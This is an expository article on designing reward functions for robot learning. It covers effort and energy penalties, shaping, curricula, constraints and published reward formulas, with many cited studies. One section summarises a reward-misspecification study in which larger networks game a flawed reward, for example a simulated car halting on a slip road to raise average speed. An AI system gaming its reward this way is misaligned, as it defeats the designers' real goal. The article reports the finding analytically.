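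Van Buuren and colleagues kept the weight on the task itself fixed and varied the weights on time and effort, which work against it. A hurried setting also makes effort more important, because it shrinks the reward for pouring but not the effort penalty, which is outside the exponential. Both groups found that too large an effort penalty stopped the arm from doing its task.

The pouring reward also has no distance term to guide the glass towards the container. When Selder and colleagues removed the distance term from their button-pressing reward and kept the bonus and an effort penalty, the arm didn't move at all. The pouring arm did learn, but it had to get some liquid onto the scale by chance before it could earn any reward for accuracy, and different training runs may have found different ways of doing that. In the button task, by contrast, Selder and colleagues first trained each setting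 from seven starting networks and saw so little variation that they cut the number of repeats.

Finally, the groups measured different things. In Selder and colleagues' experiments, some arms pressed buttons with the back of the hand, which counted as a success if the button went down. Van Buuren and colleagues would presumably have classed that as a separate behavior. A success rate can hide an even larger change. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), an already trained policy was asked to take a particular route. As the weight on that request increased, the success rate fell and then recovered, but only because the robot had stopped following the request.

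### Right-angled paths

Nagpal and colleagues used penalties to choose the shape of a movement. Their simulated arm had to carry a block to a goal, and at every step it paid a constant penalty for each coordinate in which the gripper didn't yet match the goal: 5 for x, 2.5 for y and 1 for z. Instead of heading straight for the goal, the gripper moved along one axis at a time. It reached the right x-coordinate after about 12 frames, compared with about 20 under the other rewards. (The paper gives the order of the last two axes both ways.)

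A right-angled path is longer than a straight one, but it can have a lower total penalty. Suppose the goal is ten steps away along each axis and the gripper has the same top speed in every direction. The straight path takes about 17 steps at a penalty of 8.5 per step, for a total of 147. Closing the distance along x first, then y, then z takes 30 steps, but the total is only 85 + 35 + 10 = 130. With equal penalties of 1, the straight path has the lower total, 52 to 60. If each axis had its own speed limit instead, moving along all three at once would always give the lowest total, and the right angles would need a different explanation.

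Nagpal and colleagues first tried penalties ten times as large as their final ones, and the arm didn't move in the z-direction. They attribute this to reduced exploration. For another of their rewards, where the penalties grew with distance, they had to multiply the penalties by ten instead. Both changes left the rest of the reward the same, so they altered the balance between its terms and not just the overall scale. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so these results illustrate the effect of the weights more than they measure it.

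### Energy penalties and the way robots walk

Effort penalties have also had a good effect that designers didn't spell out. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot with the reward

R = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P − (small penalties for drifting sideways and turning)

where v is the forward speed, v* is the target speed and P is the mechanical power of the motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. Nothing in the formula mentions gaits. With the same energy weight of 0.04, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, to trot at 0.9 and to bounce, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle, at 1.5. A physical robot, the 12-kilogram Unitree A1, stepped in the same order as the simulated one.

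The formula also favours moving over standing still by a wide margin. A motionless robot scores 20v* − 20v* = 0, while one moving at the target speed scores 20v* − 0.04P, which is positive as long as the energy used per metre is below 500. Fu and colleagues measured about 31 for walking and 91 for bouncing. If those figures are in the same units, the energy weight could have been about five times larger before standing still scored as well as bouncing. Even so, the robot first learned to stand still and only later to move.

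They didn't test this margin. They varied the target speed and the upright bonus together, and their only experiment on the energy weight was to set it to zero. Without the penalty, the simulated robot tapped its feet so rapidly that they expected the same motion to burn out real motors. Even with the penalty, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits when they trained the robot on perfectly flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground.

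Later studies support the main result but complicate the explanation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, penalised energy per distance travelled and also got walking at low speeds and trotting at higher ones, including on a physical robot. *DeepTransition* (2023) varied the weights on energy and on viability, roughly the ability to avoid falling, and attributed the change of gait to viability. A robot might switch to a trot because trotting uses less energy, because it would soon fall if it kept walking at that speed, or for both reasons. Seeing a gait appear under an energy penalty doesn't show which reason applies.

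Other researchers have since varied the energy weight itself. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a higher weight reduced power use but made the robot follow the commanded speed less accurately, and that training failed at weights above 10. In *LoComposition* (2026), a higher weight saved energy but made the robot less likely to cross difficult terrain. The robot still learned to walk at every weight tested. One reason may be that the penalty grew gradually during training, which can make the final weight matter less. The chosen weight of 0.008 can't be compared with the Solo12 limit of 10 because the two rewards differ in their other terms and their scaling.

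Designers who don't run a sweep often keep these weights small. *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026) gives forward speed a weight of 10 and motor work a weight of −0.005, so that the robot doesn't stop moving early in training, when it is still slow and earns little reward for speed.

For other terms, the safe range can end suddenly. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. Increasing a stability penalty improved speed tracking up to a weight of −10 but ruined it at −12. Higher weights on tracking raised the total reward but made the tracking itself worse. The total rises partly because the same behaviour earns more points, so choosing weights by total reward would have led to the wrong choice. In *MAPL* (2026), by contrast, rewards learned from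 preferences about speed, stability and smoothness needed little tuning of the exact weights, as long as the more influential goals had larger ones.

All the pouring and button-pressing policies were tested only in simulation, where a weight can seem to work because of simulator errors. The simulated scale in the pouring task often gave false readings in the first few seconds, and the researchers had to discard that data. There is some hardware evidence for walking robots. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a physical AlienGo robot, trained with an energy weight of 0.5, that saved so much effort that it ended up in a crouch. This was a single comparison with a rival method, not a sweep of weights, so it doesn't show where between 0 and 0.5 the crouching starts.

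### The same weights with a stronger learner

A weight that works for one learning algorithm may not work for a better one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the reward fixed and made the learner more capable, usually by enlarging its neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They wrote nine deliberately wrong rewards for four simulated problems (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game) and scored the resulting policies with the reward they wanted.

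In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The main example is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the car on the slip road never got anywhere.

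A larger network can carry out policies that a smaller one can't. If one of these scores highest on the written reward, the behaviour can switch abruptly, for the same reason as when a weight crosses a threshold. Checking in advance that the written reward correlates with the true one gives little protection. The two were clearly positively correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' cases, including several where the larger networks did harm.

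Most of the harmful rewards in this paper had faults other than badly chosen weights, although people often cite it as evidence about weights. Four of the nine rewards had the right features with the wrong weights, and only one of those, which penalised lane changes too lightly, is listed as harmful. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them did harm. The count of harmful rewards with wrong weights may be slightly too low, because Pan and colleagues list the video game reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement as harmless but also report that longer training on it eventually lowered the true score.

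Nine cases are too few for a reliable comparison, and none of them involves a robot arm or legs. The networks were also tiny. In the motorway example, the network that Pan and colleagues trusted to behave well had a single layer of four units. They expected the problem to grow with model size.

Later work suggests that other things matter besides the strength of the learner. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land as quickly as possible. They varied one reward weight and one setting of the learning algorithm at a time, with 100 values of each and ten training runs for every combination. This gave 100,000 runs per pair, compared with 75 in the whole pouring study, so chance differences between runs largely average out.

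The best weight on distance to the landing pad depended strongly on learning settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. The best weight on tilting hardly depended on them and was usually near zero. In some cases performance fell sharply just outside the range of weights that worked, and some weights did badly whatever the learning settings. A sweep like van Buuren and colleagues' tests the weights with one set of learning settings, so some of the weights that failed might work with another. For the route-following robot in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, the best weight depended on the step size used after training. A weight of 1 was best at one step size, but when the step size was four times as large, performance with that weight dropped to 55.6%, and a weight of 0.1 did better.

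## Experiments that vary the form and timing of added terms

An engineer who wants a running robot to keep its torso upright can specify this in several ways. The robot can earn reward whenever its torso is upright, or only for becoming more upright. The engineer can also set a maximum tilt, or leave the torso out of the reward until the robot has learned to run. Several groups have compared such versions on the same task.

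### Rewarding a posture or an improvement in posture

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They first tuned a baseline reward that rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate and penalised torque, jerky commands and falls. Once the robot ran reasonably well, they fixed the baseline weights and added three shaping terms to encourage an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs.

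Jeon and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. One added the shaping terms directly at every step, another added only the change in them from one step to the next, which is the potential-based form, and a third left them out. They tuned the two shaped versions separately and trained each of the three versions ten times. They scored all of them on the baseline reward alone, so that the shaping terms couldn't inflate the scores.

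The baseline, direct-shaping and potential-based versions all learned in about the same time. The potential-based version finished slightly higher and slightly sooner, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Its ten runs also varied less, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The gaits differed more than the scores. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both forms of shaping fixed these problems, but the directly shaped robots scored slightly below the unshaped ones on the baseline reward. That score evidently does not measure everything the designers wanted.

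Jeon and colleagues picked a target body height of 0.6 metres by hand. The robot's body averaged 0.596 metres with direct shaping and 0.639 metres with the potential-based form. The greater height was justified if the target was only a guess about how to stay upright, but the potential-based term would have failed if the robot had to fit under a shelf.

They then trained with one shaping term at a time and multiplied its tuned weight by factors from 0.1 to 10. Larger weights on the direct terms lowered the baseline reward, especially for the upright-torso term, because a running robot has to lean and sway. Changing the weights on the potential-based terms made much less difference.

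Some of that robustness is simple arithmetic. Jeon and colleagues found that a discounted potential made training unstable, so they paid the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner went on discounting at γ = 0.99. This gives up strict invariance, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is an ordinary potential-based term, and the remainder is direct shaping at a hundredth of the weight. The tuned potential-based weights were all 1, so even at ten times that value the robot received direct shaping with a weight of 0.1. The lowest weights in the direct-shaping sweep were 0.5 for the torso, 0.2 for height and 0.1 for the legs. The two sweeps therefore barely overlap in how strongly they shift the best policy. The experiment shows that large potentials didn't disrupt learning on this robot, which the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee.

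### Following a rough plan

Potential-based shaping did far worse than giving the same score directly in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021). A simulated arm had to push a box to a target on a table, and the task reward was 1 for each step with the box at the target and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote a plan by hand, as a sequence of positions for the arm and the box. One step in ten moved the arm at random, so the plan was only a rough guide. They turned the plan into a score that rose as the arm got closer to it and further along it. One group of learners received this score directly, and another received it as a potential.

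Forty agents trained with each method. An agent passed if the box ended within the target distance on average over 30 test runs. Some directly shaped agents passed after about 300 practice episodes, while none passed within 1,500 episodes with potential-based shaping or no shaping. Results were similar in two pick-and-place tasks. In an easier pushing task, more than half of the directly shaped agents passed, compared with one of the 40 potential-based agents. Training stopped as soon as an agent passed, so these figures don't show whether it would have kept the skill.

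Schubert and colleagues explain the difference with a small example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and earns 1 for walking to the right-hand end and grabbing a flag. The discount factor is 0.7, and the right-hand end has a potential of 0.5. Suppose the untrained agent walks there but never grabs the flag. Arriving earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Every further step there earns 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and after discounting these losses add up to −0.35. Going right is therefore worth zero, the same as going left. If the agent instead earns 0.5 directly for each step at that end, going right is clearly better, even before the agent has learned that grabbing the flag earns a reward.

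The same is true in general, because a potential only gives the learner the head start that Wiewiora described, and that head start soon runs out if the robot never reaches the goal by chance.

Schubert and colleagues gave up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for a stronger signal. Their weaker guarantee is that the best policy for the shaped reward eventually brings the robot to the states where the original best policy would have settled, and keeps it there, though the robot may take a different route.

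The guarantee requires a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends at the goal and at most some smaller amount Δ for every step elsewhere. A robot that never reaches the goal then earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). One that reaches it in t steps and stays there earns at least γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ), so reaching the goal earns more if γᵗ⁻¹ is greater than Δ. In the pushing task, γ was 0.9 and the shaping score could approach 0.5, so this bound covers only goals up to seven steps away. An arm that moves at most 0.1 units per step on a table 3 units wide usually needs more steps than that. Schubert and colleagues also prove that any discount factor works if the robot can always raise its reward by a fixed ratio on the next step. Their plan-based score roughly meets this condition, though the random movements prevent an exact match.

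The method would be risky in a task whose own reward comes only once, on completion, because the robot could collect more reward by hovering just short of the goal than by finishing. At γ = 0.9, hovering indefinitely for 0.49 per step gives a discounted return of 4.9, compared with 1 for finishing.

The comparison may also have somewhat disadvantaged the potential-based reward. Schubert and colleagues tuned the potential's size separately but kept the discount factor of 0.9, so Müller and Kudenko's warning about small steps applies. An arm that moves exactly along the plan from the tenth point to the eleventh earns a reward proportional to 0.9 × 11 − 10, which is slightly negative. Jeon and colleagues removed the discount for a similar reason, but nobody has tried that on the pushing task.

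Still, the two studies are compatible. The humanoid's baseline reward varied at every step, and the robot learned to run without shaping. The pushing arm received no baseline reward until the box reached the target, so shaping had to supply all the early guidance. When Schubert and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, a different learning algorithm, direct scores were only slightly better on a simple push but much better when the arm had to go round the box first.

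### Teaching the task before the manners

Penalties for effort or jerky movement cause the opposite problem, because they can discourage the exploration that a robot needs to find the task reward at all. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore leave them out at first. They write the reward as

R = (1 − w) × (task terms) + w × (behaviour terms)

where the task terms include any shaping that helps the robot learn the task. Training begins with w = 0. The program fits a line to the recent task reward and starts the second stage when the line is nearly flat, provided the robot earns at least 1.5 times as much as it did with random actions. It then raises w steadily to its final value over 200,000 steps. The program stores the two parts of each step's reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever w changes.

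Freitag and colleagues ran tests on 12 simulated control tasks with a penalty on large actions, four manipulation tasks with penalties on effort, jerk and abrupt commands, and a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a preferred speed and path. They used two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, with three runs for each setting.

| Tests | Final w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
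|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | 0.5 | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Manipulation | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. The manipulation average on the full reward rose from 0.282 to 0.349, and the whole net gain came from one task, pulling a cube with a tool, where SAC went from 0.00 to 0.29 and TD3 from −0.02 to 0.23. A gain on lifting a peg and small losses on two cube tasks cancelled out. Among the control tasks, more than half of the gain in full reward came from a task in which a jointed finger spins an object. The curriculum did worse on some other control tasks, including a swimming task where TD3 dropped from 0.51 to 0.38.

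This fits the researchers' explanation that the method works best when the robot can learn the task but the behaviour terms obstruct the necessary exploration. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues had already found this pattern with an earlier version of the method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024). That version made little difference to balancing a pole on a cart, where small actions suit the task anyway, or to tasks that the robot couldn't learn even without penalties.

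The curriculum also worked over a wider range of weights. In the manipulation tasks, a final w of 0.25 badly hurt ordinary training, while the robots trained in two stages still succeeded almost every time. At 0.5, the two-stage robots did worse but still succeeded more often than those trained the ordinary way. At 0.75, both methods had success rates near zero.

All the added terms in these tasks penalise movement, so the collapse at 0.75 may occur because doing nothing is the best policy at that weight, rather than because learning failed. If so, the curriculum cannot help, since it does not change which policy is best. Similarly, when the researchers let w shrink the wheeled robot's bonus for reaching the goal, ignoring the task became the better policy, so they moved the bonus outside the weighting. A designer who uses the curriculum still has to choose a reward that favours doing the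 task over ignoring it.

The exact timing mattered less. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early but still beat training on the full reward from the start, and later switches gave similar results to one another. A sudden change in w worked almost as well as a gradual one. The 2024 version switched when the policy fitted its value estimates closely enough. The threshold for this had to be set differently for different tasks and algorithms, and some runs never switched.

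The two papers differ on why the method works. In the 2024 paper, resetting the neural networks at the switch substantially reduced performance, which suggested that the method depended on the skill learned in the first stage. In the 2026 paper, reset networks soon recovered to a similar level. The later experiment raised w slowly, so these networks had a long time to relearn the task under light penalties. Neither paper tests a physical robot. In both papers, the formula for the wheeled robot's path term increases with distance from the path, presumably by mistake, since the text describes the term as a penalty.

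*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Effort Weight Adaptation, a schedule that adjusts the effort penalty during gait training to reduce its conflict with the other goals. Schedules don't always help, however. Freitag and colleagues cite a three-stage curriculum for automated trucks that was largely ineffective.

In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) kept the reward fixed and changed the experience the robot learned from. They rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for its speed, and it learned to drag its torso along the ground. They then filled a quarter of its stored experience with data from a conventional controller, which plans each movement using a model of the robot. The walker then learned to walk upright in all five runs with each of two algorithms, and earned a similar total reward. Larger shares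 of controller data produced irregular gaits.

A four-legged robot with a two-term reward changed from vibrating its legs to trotting, and its gait looked comparable to one trained with 21 tuned terms. The engineer still has to describe the desired gait somewhere, in this case in the controller's cost function. But scooting and walking scored about equally under the same reward, and which one the robot learned depended on the training data.

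### Using hints on condition that they help

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) proposes a different safeguard, called HEPO. It divides the reward into a task reward, such as 1 for an open cabinet, and *heuristic* terms, which are everything the designer added to help. The robot maximises the sum of the two, but its policy must do at least as well on the task as a policy trained on the heuristic terms alone.

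The program trains both policies at once. Each collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it. The main policy's reward is

(1 + α) × (task reward) + (heuristic reward)

If the main policy falls behind the heuristic-only policy on the task, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it gets ahead, α falls, though never below zero. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed balance.

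Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, most of which involved manipulation with two robot hands. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained only on the benchmark's heuristic reward gets about 1, then averaged the middle half of the runs. HEPO scored 1.13, a fixed mixture of task and heuristic rewards scored 0.84, and the task reward alone scored 0.17. HEPO had a modest advantage over the heuristic-only policy, beating it in about 62% of comparisons.

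Potential-based shaping scored 0.02. This agrees with the pushing experiments, but it is a weak test of the method because the researchers used the entire heuristic reward as the potential. Such a reward can include penalties on actions, which are poor indicators of how promising a state is.

HEPO had a larger advantage with rewards that people wrote quickly. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, and Lee and colleagues trained policies on all twelve. The typical score was 0.94 with HEPO and 0.44 with ordinary training, and HEPO did significantly better on nine of the rewards. Even with ordinary training, five of the students' rewards produced scores of about 1.5 or 1.6, well above the score from the benchmark's heavily engineered reward.

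Both methods scored zero on the other three rewards. Two of these had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving *away* from the cabinet. HEPO's condition doesn't protect against this, because a policy trained on such a reward never opens the cabinet and its task score is zero. The main policy can match that score without doing anything useful, so nothing drives α up.

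The comparison policy matters for the same reason in EIPO, an older method that requires the robot to do at least as well as a policy trained on the task reward alone. In these tasks that policy usually learned very little, and EIPO scored only 0.27. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task.

### Limits in physical units

A designer who penalises foot slip with a weight has to decide how much walking performance to give up for a given reduction in slip. The weight alone doesn't determine how much the feet will slip, because that also depends on the robot and on every other reward term. With a limit such as "at most 0.1 metres per second on average", the designer specifies the result directly and leaves the training algorithm to work out how strongly to discourage slip.

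Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used both reward terms and limits to train walking controllers for seven simulated robots, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to a 135-kilogram humanoid. The reward had only three terms: following the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth commands. Eleven limits covered the other requirements. Some restricted how often an event happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. Others restricted an average, such as the speed of a foot while on the ground.

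One algorithm enforces a limit by adding log(d − J)/t to the objective, where J is the discounted total of the restricted quantity, d is the limit on that total and t is an adjustable constant. The size of its slope with respect to J, 1/(t(d − J)), acts as a penalty weight. With t = 100, the weight is 1 when the margin d − J is 0.01 but only 0.01 when the margin is 1, so a limit that the robot easily respects has almost no effect.

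Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between penalties and limits with a robot that ran forward but hit the ground with its body, slipped and didn't trot. They fixed these faults one at a time, first with penalties and then with limits.

| Fault | Penalty weights tried | Limit tried |
|---|---|---|
| Body contact | 1, then 100, then 10,000 | 2.5% of steps |
| Foot slip | 1, then 100, then 10,000, then 1,000 | 0.1 m/s on average |
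| Wrong gait | 100, then 10,000 | 2.5% mismatch |

The penalties took nine rounds of training and the limits took three. The penalties also interfered with one another. A slip weight of 10,000 cut the reward for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78. After the researchers lowered that weight, the gait penalty made the feet slip more again. The method's inventors ran this demonstration and chose both sequences of attempts, so the ratio of nine to three is only an illustration.

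The transfer test is stronger evidence. The researchers tuned an ordinary 12-term reward for one quadruped, Raibo, and applied it to another, ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. They changed only the torque weight, which was automatically corrected for the robot's mass. ANYmal C walked poorly and held its legs far from the intended posture, because the same terms produced rewards of very different sizes on its body. When trained with limits, it followed commands about as well as Raibo did.

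On Raibo itself, however, the version with limits followed commands less accurately than the 12-term reward, with an error of 0.498 against 0.359. The researchers traced this to the formula for the tracking reward. When the version with limits used the same formula as the 12-term reward, its error on Raibo fell to 0.367, but its error on ANYmal C was 0.547, so the transfer was less complete than in the first test.

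Limits can be wrong too. A foot clearance of 7 centimetres suits ANYmal C but is too high for the much smaller Mini-cheetah. Kim and colleagues had to choose the humanoid's hip ranges by watching videos of it walking. They set the limits on slip and unwanted body motion by looking at training logs, which is close to ordinary tuning. If no policy can satisfy all the limits at once, the method cannot find a solution.

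A well-chosen limit can also give poor results if its enforcement settings are wrong. With t = 10, the robot stayed far inside its limits and followed commands badly. With t = 1,000, the penalty came too late, and unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. A single setting of t worked for all seven robots.

The limit on joint torque is 0.025, but each of the 12 joints contributes only a twelfth of the cost, so a single joint could exceed its range 30% of the time without breaking the limit. The limit alone therefore doesn't protect a motor, although the measured costs were much lower, including in about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by the physical Raibo. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) makes the broader point that learned controllers can't guarantee staying within physical limits during or after training.

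*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) combines a velocity-tracking reward with limits on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration for the two-legged robot Bolt. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) also uses limits, and enforces them by randomly cutting off future rewards when the robot exceeds one. This avoids penalties that are hard to tune.

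An untrained robot breaks most of its limits, so Kim and colleagues temporarily loosen each one to slightly above the robot's current cost and tighten it as the robot improves. As in the two-stage curriculum, the robot doesn't face the full restrictions while it is still learning to move.

The choice between a constraint and a reward term depends partly on the quantity involved. Freitag and colleagues object that energy efficiency and smoothness have no natural threshold, since less effort is always better if the task doesn't suffer. Kim and colleagues in effect agree, because they kept torque and smoothness in the reward. The torque weight was the only reward weight they had to adjust from robot to robot. Even before the correction for mass, it ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid to 0.03 for Mini-cheetah.

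## Reward functions published with working robots

The experiments described so far changed one part of a reward at a time. An engineer who needs a robot to walk or lift something usually changes many parts until the robot can do the task, then publishes the final formula in an appendix. These formulas are good evidence of what engineers do but weaker evidence of which terms are necessary, because they leave out the versions that failed, and few papers test what happens when a given term is removed.

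### Twenty-three terms for fifty robots

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained policies for simulated legged robots, including one policy that controls 50 of them: 15 quadrupeds, 31 bipeds and humanoids, and 4 hexapods. Each robot has to follow a commanded velocity and turning rate. The results are simulated, but they say that the same training pipeline transfers to physical robots. The reward for each step is

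r̃ = 2T₁ + T₂ + c(0.05 − penalties)

r = max(r̃, 0) + 0.05c

T₁ is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in metres per second, and T₂ has the same form for the turning rate. Both 0.05s are *alive bonuses*, which the robot earns for every step until the episode ends. The coefficient c rises from 0 to 1 during training. (A factor of 0.02, the length of a step in seconds, multiplies everything and is omitted here.)

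A robot that follows its commands perfectly earns 3 per step before penalties and bonuses. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still earns about 0.04 for velocity and 1 for not turning, so walking is better only if it adds less than about 2 per step in penalties. At a commanded 0.5 metres per second, standing still earns 1.74, and that limit falls to about 1.3.

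The table lists the 19 penalties. Bohlinger and Peters give formulas but almost no reasons, so the last column is an inference.

| What the penalty measures | Coefficient | What it probably prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | 2 | bobbing up and down |
| Acceleration at the motion sensor, squared | 0.0001 | jolts |
| Roll and pitch rate, squared | 0.05 | rocking |
| Roll and pitch angle, squared | 10 | leaning |
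| Joint angle's distance from a nominal pose, squared | 20 | odd postures |
| Joint angle beyond its limit | 40 | running into mechanical stops |
| Joint speed above 90% of its limit | 5 | relying on speeds the motor can barely reach |
| Joint speed, squared | 0.0004 | frantic movement |
| Joint acceleration, squared | 0.000005 | vibration |
| Joint torque, squared | 0.0004 | strain and overheating |
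| Positive mechanical power | 0.0004 | wasted energy |
| Change in the action since the last step, squared | 3 | jittery commands |
| Change in that change, squared | 0.1 | commands that swing back and forth |
| Number of self-collisions | 2 | legs striking each other |
| Error in body height, squared | 30 | crouching or stretching |
| Foot in the air for less than 0.4 seconds, adjusted for robot size | 3 | rapid tapping |
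| Left and right feet both off the ground | 1 | hopping |
| Sliding speed of a foot on the ground, squared | 0.1 | skating |
| Downward speed of a foot, squared | 0.2 | stamping |

Many of the penalties in the table overlap. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty from their quadruped's reward, the robot tapped its feet rapidly. That fault would trigger at least eight of the listed penalties, including those on joint speed, torque, power and time in the air. The table doesn't show whether two or three of them would have been enough to prevent it.

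The penalty for lifting a left and a right foot at the same time seems to reflect its designers' preference about gait. It would have discouraged the bounce that Fu and colleagues' robot learned at high speed.

It is unclear whether the nominal-pose penalty applies to every joint. If it does, an average deviation of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) would reduce the reward by 1.8 per step, which is a lot for legs that have to swing. The policy receives a flag for joints that should hold their nominal position, such as a humanoid's arms, so the penalty may apply only to those, although the printed formula has no such condition.

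Bohlinger and Peters use the same coefficients for all 50 robots. They average the joint and foot terms over the number of joints or feet a robot has, so the terms stay a similar size. This addresses the problem Kim and colleagues had when they moved a 12-term reward to a heavier quadruped. The drawback is that a single joint counts for less on a robot with more joints. A joint 0.1 radians past its limit is penalized 0.33 on a quadruped with 12 joints but only 0.13 on a humanoid with 30.

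Scores differed between robots even though they shared the same coefficients. A perfect 1,000-step episode would earn 62 with the 0.02 included. Policies trained separately for each type of robot earned 41 on the standard Unitree Go2 quadruped, 30 on the MIT Humanoid and 20 on the hexapod Golem. The reward may suit some bodies better than others, or some bodies may be harder to control.

### Phasing in penalties and clipping the score

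At full strength, the penalties would outweigh the tracking reward for an untrained robot. Its actions begin as random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the squared change from one action to the next averages 2 and incurs a penalty of 6 per step. The related penalty on swings adds 0.6, for a total of 6.6, whereas even perfect tracking would give a reward of only 3.

With c at 0, the robot earns reward only for tracking, and the penalties grow as its performance improves. This resembles Freitag and colleagues' two-stage training, except that as c rises, the program also varies the robots' bodies more widely and relaxes a rule that ends an episode when the body sinks too low. Any benefit of starting with light penalties is therefore hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

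The second safeguard is the max( ) in the formula, which replaces a negative score with zero. Every step then earns at least zero, so a clumsy robot can't increase its total reward by falling over to end the episode early.

Clipping the reward at zero can favour gaits with occasional violent jolts, an effect that isn't obvious from the table of coefficients. Suppose two gaits both track perfectly, earning 3 per step before penalties, and both incur penalties averaging 2 per step. The first incurs 2 on every step, so it earns 1 each time. The second incurs nothing on three steps and 8 on the fourth, so it earns 3, 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2.25. A plain weighted sum would score the two gaits equally. With clipping, a jolt can lower the total reward by at most the tracking reward for that step, however much it would damage a gearbox. Bohlinger and Peters don't report whether any of their robots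 learned to move like this.

The two alive bonuses differ only in whether they are inside the max( ). When large penalties bring the rest of the score to zero, only the bonus outside the max( ) still rewards the robot for staying up. However, this bonus may matter only in the middle of training. It is zero when c is 0, and by the time c reaches 1 the height rule no longer ends any episode. If nothing else ends episodes early, every policy then collects the same bonus, so it does not affect their ranking.

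### Copying a person instead

*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to reproduce recorded human movement, adapted to the robot's body. The reward includes only two penalties, and the policy runs on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The recordings contain over 102 million frames at 50 frames per second, or nearly 570 hours.

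Five terms reward the robot for matching the recording. The term for body height has a weight of 0.5, and the terms for the positions, rotations, speeds and turning rates of its body parts each have a weight of 1. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for staying alive. The penalties are 0.1 times the squared change in the action and 10 for each joint outside its range.

The recordings make many other penalties unnecessary. A person walking normally stays upright, takes steps of a reasonable length and doesn't slide their feet, so a robot that copies the walk closely will do the same. About ten of Bohlinger and Peters's penalties describe this kind of posture or footwork. Recordings of people contain no information about the load on a robot's motors, but Zeng and colleagues' reward still has no torque or power penalty. A humanoid can evidently work without one, at least when it copies human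 movement.

Terms that reward matching a recorded motion still need careful design. Zeng and colleagues object to earlier rewards that ignored where the robot was in the room, because walking forward and marching on the spot then earn almost the same reward. Their position term is exp(−e²/0.09), where e² is the average squared position error of the body parts, with positions in metres. If the recorded person walks at 1 metre per second and the robot marches on the spot, the term falls from 1 to about 0.00002 within a second.

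The two rewards appear to penalize jittery commands by similar amounts, although Bohlinger and Peters use a coefficient of 3 and Zeng and colleagues use 0.1. Bohlinger and Peters average the penalty over the joints, while Zeng and colleagues appear to sum it over the G1's 29 joints, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 2.9 on the average. This comparison assumes that a unit of action moves a joint by a similar amount on both robots. Copying a coefficient from one paper into the other's formula would change the penalty about thirtyfold.

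### Necessity and habit

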